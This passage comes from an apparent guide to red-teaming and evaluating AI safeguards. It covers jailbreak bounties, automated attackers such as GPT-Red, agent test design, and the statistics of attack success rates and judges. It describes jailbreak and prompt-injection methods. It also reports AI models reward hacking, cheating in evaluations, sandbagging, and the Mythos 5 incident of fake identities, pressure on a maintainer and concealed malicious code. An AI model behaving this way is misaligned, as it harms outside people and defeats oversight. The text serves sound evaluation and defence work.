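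This was a well-designed bounty. The organisers defined failure in advance, paid for the result they cared about, and estimated the effort, which most bounties don't do. However, the prototype refused far too many legitimate requests for ordinary use. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the evidence for the practical version came from the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues later criticised.

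A year later, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* what they believe is the first fully automated method to find universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers, using only black-box access. Several of them work at UK AISI. Their success means that a bounty can go unclaimed for thousands of hours even though someone with a better method could find a working attack. Anthropic had meanwhile built a more efficient successor to the classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank testers recruited through HackerOne, UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the new system.

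### Six hours against GPT-5.5, and the models that followed

UK AISI needed much less time to break the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model worked as an agent over many turns. This was the attack for which the experts had used Codex to build a harness.

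OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration error. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external campaigns. That is encouraging as far as those jailbreaks go, but it doesn't show that the institute's experts would have needed more than another six hours to break it.

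For its next model, OpenAI searched on a far larger scale. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. The company tried the best attack on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls.

With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. This matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which limits the harm an attacker can do with them. With the safeguards on, the attacker still solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added more protections, the share fell to 0%.

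The 0% applies to one attack. Over the same period, UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

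UK AISI had access that criminals would lack. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, see the monitor's reasoning, and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Outsiders would probably take longer, so an institute with this access can find holes before a patient attacker does. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly harder to jailbreak than Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier campaigns to check that they no longer worked, then attacked the model with its newest automated red-teamers. In a separate account, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate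 doesn't measure how many hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

### Why an optimiser keeps finding the same flaw

OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often reuse known strategies or produce varied new attacks that don't work. Both problems follow from how developers reward these attackers.

Suppose a role-play trick succeeds on 90% of attempts and a translation trick on 40%. A program that earns one point for each success does best by using role-play every time. As training goes on, it will stop trying translation, and the developer may collect 10,000 examples of one flaw and none of the other.

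A diversity reward gives the program extra points for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. If an unfamiliar attack earns a bonus of 0.6 and a copy earns none, the translation trick now averages 1.0 points and another copy of the role-play trick only 0.9, so the program switches. But if the bonus were 1.0, the program could outscore role-play by producing original nonsense that never worked. The measure of difference also matters, because a program rewarded for using different words may paraphrase the same trick.

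OpenAI's 2024 method rewarded the attacker for both diversity and success. It also used a strong model to generate many harmful goals and trained the attacker on each, so some of the variety came from the goals. Nasr and colleagues kept their search varied by sorting candidates into a grid by length and by how much they differed from one another. Each cell kept only its best candidate, so one successful trick couldn't fill the pool.

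People need similar incentives. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, contestants lost points for every token they used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. This gave contestants a reason to keep looking for shorter attacks even after someone had found one that worked. An organiser who wants variety could pay most for the first example of each new kind of attack.

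### What AI testers have changed

The automated attackers of 2025 mostly followed procedures that researchers had written. OpenAI's GPT-Red, from 2026, has more freedom. It has a terminal where it can write and run code, and a tool for trying attacks on the target. It can write a program that generates variations of an attack, compare the results and edit the most promising one. In an early OpenAI experiment with another model as the attacker, the attacker succeeded more often when it tried attacks one after another and could see the earlier results than when it made the same number of separate attempts.

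OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing. In each round, the attacker gets a setting and a goal, such as making an agent delete a directory. It practises on the defender, then submits one final attack. Automated checks give the attacker no reward if it altered anything that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. Training against several different defenders at once discouraged GPT-Red from relying on one model's quirks. *GPT-Red* describes this as the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of a language model.

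The company then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first.

The October 2025 test had the opposite result, with people beating the search by 100% to 69%, but it used different targets and scenarios, and GPT-Red had already practised on many models. Nasr and colleagues also counted a scenario as a human success if any one of hundreds of contestants managed it. GPT-Red's result is good evidence that a trained agent can outperform contestants at planting instructions in an agent's data. It isn't evidence about expert jailbreakers working on cyber or biological safeguards, where UK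 AISI's results suggest the opposite.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside a simulation. After practising on a close copy, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three goals that OpenAI had set. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

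Machines have a weaker record of finding new kinds of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering one, in which the attacker writes text that imitates the target's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition had already used fake reasoning, and the organisers listed it among the most common strategies. GPT-Red may have found the idea independently or developed a much stronger version. Nasr and colleagues also looked through the attacks from their evolutionary search and noticed no completely new strategy.

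Once someone has found a flaw, machines are very good at producing the thousands of examples developers need to train it away. The fake-reasoning attacks now work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work 0.05% of the time. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% mostly measures how well the model learned to resist an attacker it was trained against.

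Whether manual or automated searching costs less depends on how often the developer needs to test. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes came to about $2.80 for each successful attack, excluding staff and the cost of running the models. If a GPU-hour cost $1, OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $700,000, about four times Gray Swan's entire prize fund. UK AISI's six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 cost far less than either. However, a developer that has trained an automated attacker can run it on every new checkpoint at short notice, while experts need time and payment for every round.

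A company that releases several models a year can justify training its own attack model. Someone commissioning a single test would do better to hire an expert and pay for access to a general-purpose model. The expert can supply the first idea and notice when a strange reply is worth pursuing, and the model can try variations of that idea. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success along with the success rate, since an attack that works once in 100 attempts is still a threat if attempts are cheap.

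OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outside evaluators have to build their automated attackers from public models, which may refuse to write the attacks.

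## Testing agents safely and spotting distorted results

The ten prepared tasks in the 40-hour plan all involve breaking into a practice network, so someone has to build one. Testers who ask a chatbot for dangerous advice only have to read its reply. When an assistant can browse the web, run code and work on one task for hours, testers also have to watch its actions and make sure they hurt nobody.

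### How an agent test works

For hacking tasks, evaluators usually build a cyber range, a network that imitates real systems. They hide a flag (a string of letters and numbers) in it, and the agent passes if it finds the flag. The agent works from a sandbox, a sealed environment that should keep it away from the evaluator's other computers. Tests of office assistants might use a mock mailbox or calendar instead.

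To test for prompt injection, evaluators plant instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an invitation in the mock calendar might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. They then check the mailbox to see whether the messages went out. The agent's account of what it did is weaker evidence because it may be false.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs its tests. Staff first try the model on a small set of tasks, choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on tokens and time. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the transcripts (step-by-step records of what the agent wrote and did) and decide whether to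 change any scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### How the harness and budget change the score

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent on a long task may exceed the limit. Some harnesses use compaction, which preserves the information that matters for the task as the record grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction, so a harness without it would have made the model look weaker than it was. The company now asks people who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, the harness many of its customers use.

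The token budget also affects results, because an agent with more tokens can try more routes and recover from more mistakes. In a UK AISI cyber test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. UK AISI has also found that raising token budgets changes how fast the best models appear to be improving, so a fixed budget can distort a trend as well as a single score.

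An agent's score on a capture-the-flag test is a lower bound on its ability. Finding the flag shows that the agent can do so under those conditions, but an agent that runs out of tokens first might have succeeded with another million. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

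Evaluators should therefore test several budgets, publish all the results, and say which budget the attacker in their threat model could afford. If a million tokens cost $5, a run of 100 million would cost $500. The lone attacker in the 40-hour plan could pay for four such runs with $2,000, while a criminal gang might pay for hundreds.

### What can distort a score

A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. OpenAI lists several hazards that evaluators should check for and report.

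| Hazard | Usual effect | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Raises the score | The agent succeeds without doing the expected work | Review transcripts, rescore, and publish the results before and after |
| Refusals | Lower a capability score | The agent declines the task | Count them, or use a helpful-only model |
| Contamination | Raises the score | The agent knows details of the task before finding them, or looks up the solution | Use new or private tasks, and block pages with answers |
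| Broken tasks | Usually lower the score | Nobody can solve the task, or a correct solution fails | Have a person solve it first by the intended route |
| Sandbagging | Lowers the score | Results fall when a high score would have a cost | Run the task with and without that cost, and compare |
| Evaluation awareness | Makes behaviour look better | The model's reasoning mentions a test | Vary the clues, and compare with ordinary use |

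### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5.4 first scored a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted runs with detected cheating.

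| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Even apart from the cheating, its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default, but it may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better if there is time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

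In July 2026, UK AISI studied cheating in its own cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. An AI reviewer searched the transcripts for such actions, and the institute checked the reviewer's accuracy against examples people had identified. All five models tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1% of runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target and probed the testing software for answers. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less, so the institute suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

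Asking a model about its cheating is not a reliable check. When the institute did this, models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating. The institute therefore has people review transcripts for all its published capability results, and it warns that the AI reviewer probably missed some cases.

Evaluators can still learn something useful from some shortcuts. Hamin and Edelman, at CAISI, searched the centre's old transcripts and found that on one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a false success in which the agent had crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. They rightly call this cheating, because the benchmark was supposed to measure skill at exploiting that flaw. But the owner of a real server would want to know that the agent could crash it, so evaluators should record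 such results separately.

The newest models appear to cheat much less on some tests. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker whose reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

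### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. A reader needs both scores and the number of refusals, because an attacker who got past the safeguards might get the agent to solve some of the 20 tasks it refused.

Contamination happens when a model has seen a task or its answer in training, or can look it up during the test. Hamin and Edelman found agents searching the web for walkthroughs of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and downloading newer versions of programs they were supposed to repair. These shortcuts produced successes in only 0.3% and 0.1% of the logs, respectively. Both figures are minimums from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents would take such shortcuts.

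A task may be broken because a file is missing, a service keeps failing or the answer key is wrong. This usually makes the agent look less capable, but it can also lead it to behave worse. In one UK AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute says the attempt could have worked if the systems had been less secure.

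### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model may sandbag, or score badly on purpose, to avoid the consequences of a good score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this in a scenario where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly in each version of the test, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging.

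In 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of counterfactual versions. The threat meant to tempt the model to underperform may also have revealed the test's purpose, so the high scores don't show what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.

The same problem affects low rates of cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.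 Still, it is a reason to doubt that Fable 5.2's low score on Gray Swan's tracker shows how often it cheats in ordinary work.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to hide them. An outside test shortly before release can't establish whether a model has improved or learned to hide its faults, which is one argument for evaluators with deep access inside the company.

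Evaluators can try to make tests look more like ordinary work, but this is difficult. UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The agents that acted against real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' cyber-misuse classifiers off. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they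 had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

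In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

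One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so the runs were no longer independent. This would have undermined the statistics even if no outsiders had been involved.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The institute hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

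If Mythos 5 didn't believe its targets were real, the incident may be weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice because a model that readily finds bad reasons to think people aren't real is dangerous to them.

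XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. But in September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

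Testers can also give agents internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

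### The new controls and what they cost

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and began scanning past transcripts for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, which is a reasonable choice for its expertise but is less clearly independent because the institute is one of its donors.

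On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced that it could resume most testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, had supported the work. The institute had made three changes:

- Tighter network controls limit what agents can reach, and staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
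- Monitoring built for the tests follows each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task's scope.
- Staff design tests on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and check that each task is solvable by the intended route.

These controls make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can download any tool and write to anyone, so an agent that can't may achieve less in the test than the attacker would. An obviously restricted network may also make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators can recover some realism with local copies of common software, a list of permitted sites and simulated people for the agent to contact.

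Where safe testing and accurate results still conflict, containment should come first, because an evaluator can label a low score as a lower bound but can't undo an attack on someone outside the test. UK AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Web browsing is part of the product, so testers following the 40-hour plan could let the assistant read web pages but block it from posting, sending messages or opening accounts outside the practice network. Each task should state which machines the assistant may attack, and someone with the power to stop the runs should watch them. The final report should list everything the testers blocked, since an attack that depended on emailing a real employee could not have succeeded under these rules.

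## Scoring attacks and calculating with success rates

When the ten people testing the 40-hour claim finish, they will have thousands of replies from the assistant. Someone has to decide which replies count as successful attacks, calculate the success rate, and work out what it implies about attackers who weren't in the test. A mistake at any of these steps can shift the result more than a real change in the safeguards would.

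### What a success rate estimates

If an attack gets forbidden answers to 13 of 50 harmful requests, its success rate is 26%. People quote this figure because they think it shows what would happen with other requests at other times. They are using the 50 requests as a sample to estimate a probability they can't observe.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that testers should define this probability before they estimate it. Their definition takes the form of a threat model with three parts:

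- a success criterion, which states what kinds of reply count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the tested ones are supposed to represent
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows, can access and can spend

A real test only approximates the first two, using a judge (a person, a rule or another model) in place of the success criterion and a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. In the 40-hour plan, ten prepared tasks represent every break-in a skilled attacker might want help with. If all ten involved web servers, the test would reveal little about attacks on email.

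The name "attack success rate" is misleading because most studies count goals rather than attacks. If a tester makes 50 attempts at one goal and only the last succeeds, the study usually records one success out of one.

### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities the rates estimate should be worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however large the samples. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate should accurately estimate its own probability.

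Published comparisons often give one attack more tries than another. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a gradient-based attack. But their attack collected 392 replies to each request and needed only one to be harmful, while the gradient-based attack got a single reply. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries.

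Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests, 49 settings and 49 replies per setting. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose with temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Most of this apparent gain came from counting a request as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but they raised others from practically zero to slightly above it, and that small chance becomes a large one over 49 tries.

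They also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who gives a new attack 50 tries should check that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

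That earlier comparison also had a validity problem, because many of the requests it labeled harmful weren't. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Answering the other nine would still worsen a model's safety score.

These experiments used models from 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the same counting problem arises with any model that samples its replies.

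### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 1.4% of single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, a current value of p = 0.014. At that rate, fifty independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986^50).

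However, 1.4% is an average over requests. Suppose attempts never work on half the requests and work 2.8% of the time on the other half. The average for a single attempt is still 1.4%, but 50 attempts per request succeed on only about 38% of requests.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1.4% | Half have p = 0, half have p = 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 12% |
| 50 | 51% | 38% |
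| 200 | 94% | 50% |

The second column grows more slowly and can never pass 50%, because extra attempts on the unbreakable requests achieve nothing and a second success on the same request doesn't count. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the risk whenever some requests are harder than others, which is almost always the case. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing the rate for each request.

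Success rates vary between people as well as between requests. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, someone who made 50 would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, although participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. Many probably gave up early, and the rest can't all have had the same odds.

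Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changes letters in the request, and the other adds text written by a trained model. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. A developer who saw only single-attempt rates would have worried about the wrong attack, at least if real attackers can try 15 times.

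### No failures in 300 trials

If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 attacks would all fail less than one time in 20. When every attack fails, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of attacks.

If a product with many users faces a million similar attempts, an upper bound of 1% on the success rate still allows up to about 10,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a success.

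The calculation also needs a judge that never misses a success. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise the share of harmful replies that safety judges missed by as much as 24 percentage points. If a judge misses a quarter of real successes, the bound rises only modestly, from 1% to about 1.3%. The larger danger is an attacker who writes prompts that make the model's reply look harmless to the judge. In the same study, some judges missed every harmful reply under such attacks.

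Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem for the calculation, which assumes that later attempts resemble the 300 in the test. Such an attacker may learn from 300 failures how to succeed on attempt 301. Nasr and colleagues re-examined defences with near-zero reported attack success rates, and no calculation from those rates could have shown how badly the defences would do against adaptive attacks.

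The 40-hour plan deals with this by counting each tester, rather than each prompt, as one trial. Each tester can adapt freely for 40 hours and either ends up with a working method or doesn't. If all ten fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed is 26%. The developer could truthfully say that nobody broke the assistant in 400 hours of expert work, even though one in four such attackers might still be able to. Lowering the bound below 10% would take 29 unsuccessful testers, and lowering it below 1% would take about 300, which few developers would pay for.

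If one of the ten succeeds, the developer's claim is false as stated. The success rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 45%.

The plan requires a method to work again when repeated, which also guards against methods that pass by chance. A useless method that gets a "usable" answer on each task 10% of the time, through luck or a judge's mistake, has only about a one in 6,800 chance of passing at least six of ten tasks. But if the ten testers try a total of 1,000 such methods, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. The chance of one passing twice is small enough to ignore.

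### How a judge's errors change the rate

Language models now do most of the judging because people are slow and expensive. Suppose a model judges 1,000 replies, of which 20 (2%) are harmful. It catches 18 of the harmful replies (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones (5%). The tester reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate.

The error runs upwards here because harmless replies vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small share of mistakes among them swamps the real successes. When most attacks succeed, missed successes matter more and the reported rate comes out too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening:

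true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real successes caught − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. To estimate the judge's error rates, the tester has people label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one fairly poor judge, about 200 labelled replies would be needed to get the uncertainty below ten percentage points.

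That precision is not enough to measure a rate of 2%. If the false-positive rate in the example were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge flags 60% of harmful replies and 50% of harmless ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate. For rare failures, it is better to have a person check every reply the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

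A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the safe replies, for a reported failure rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, for a reported failure rate of 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a safe way of replying that judges often mistook for harmful.

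In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much judges' scores can differ. They scored attacks on three small open models with three judges. The crudest searches for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3, that rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

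| Method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language, such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Wrapping the request in nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Repeating the plain request 100 times (one model only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranks first among eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching judge counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal, so a paper that used only this judge would have reported translation as a highly effective attack.

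The last row combines a judge's errors with repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 100 harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack which generates many candidates can look better only because it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues checked the repeated requests by hand and estimated a true figure of about 42%, though they call this informal.

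The study is small, and the team neither repeated the whole experiment nor measured the Qwen3 judge's accuracy. They also used Qwen3 to help build two of the attacks that the model later scored, a practice they advise against.

### Scoring the request as well as the reply

A single yes-or-no judgement suits cybersecurity less well than some other subjects, because defenders ask for much the same things as criminals. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale, scores cyber misuse tests. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, so the article is partly an advertisement, but the scoring scheme is good.

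Graders score the user's request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target.

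The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. When a model gives a user a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates the finding medium if the user asked for help checking their own code and critical if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, since an attacker may split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Graders also ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester".

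Under this scheme a model can also fail by refusing. Scale writes each topic in four versions and checks that the model gets more cautious as the risk rises. The attack success rate alone would not reveal excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score of zero but be useless to the people who protect hospitals and banks.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights are public, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

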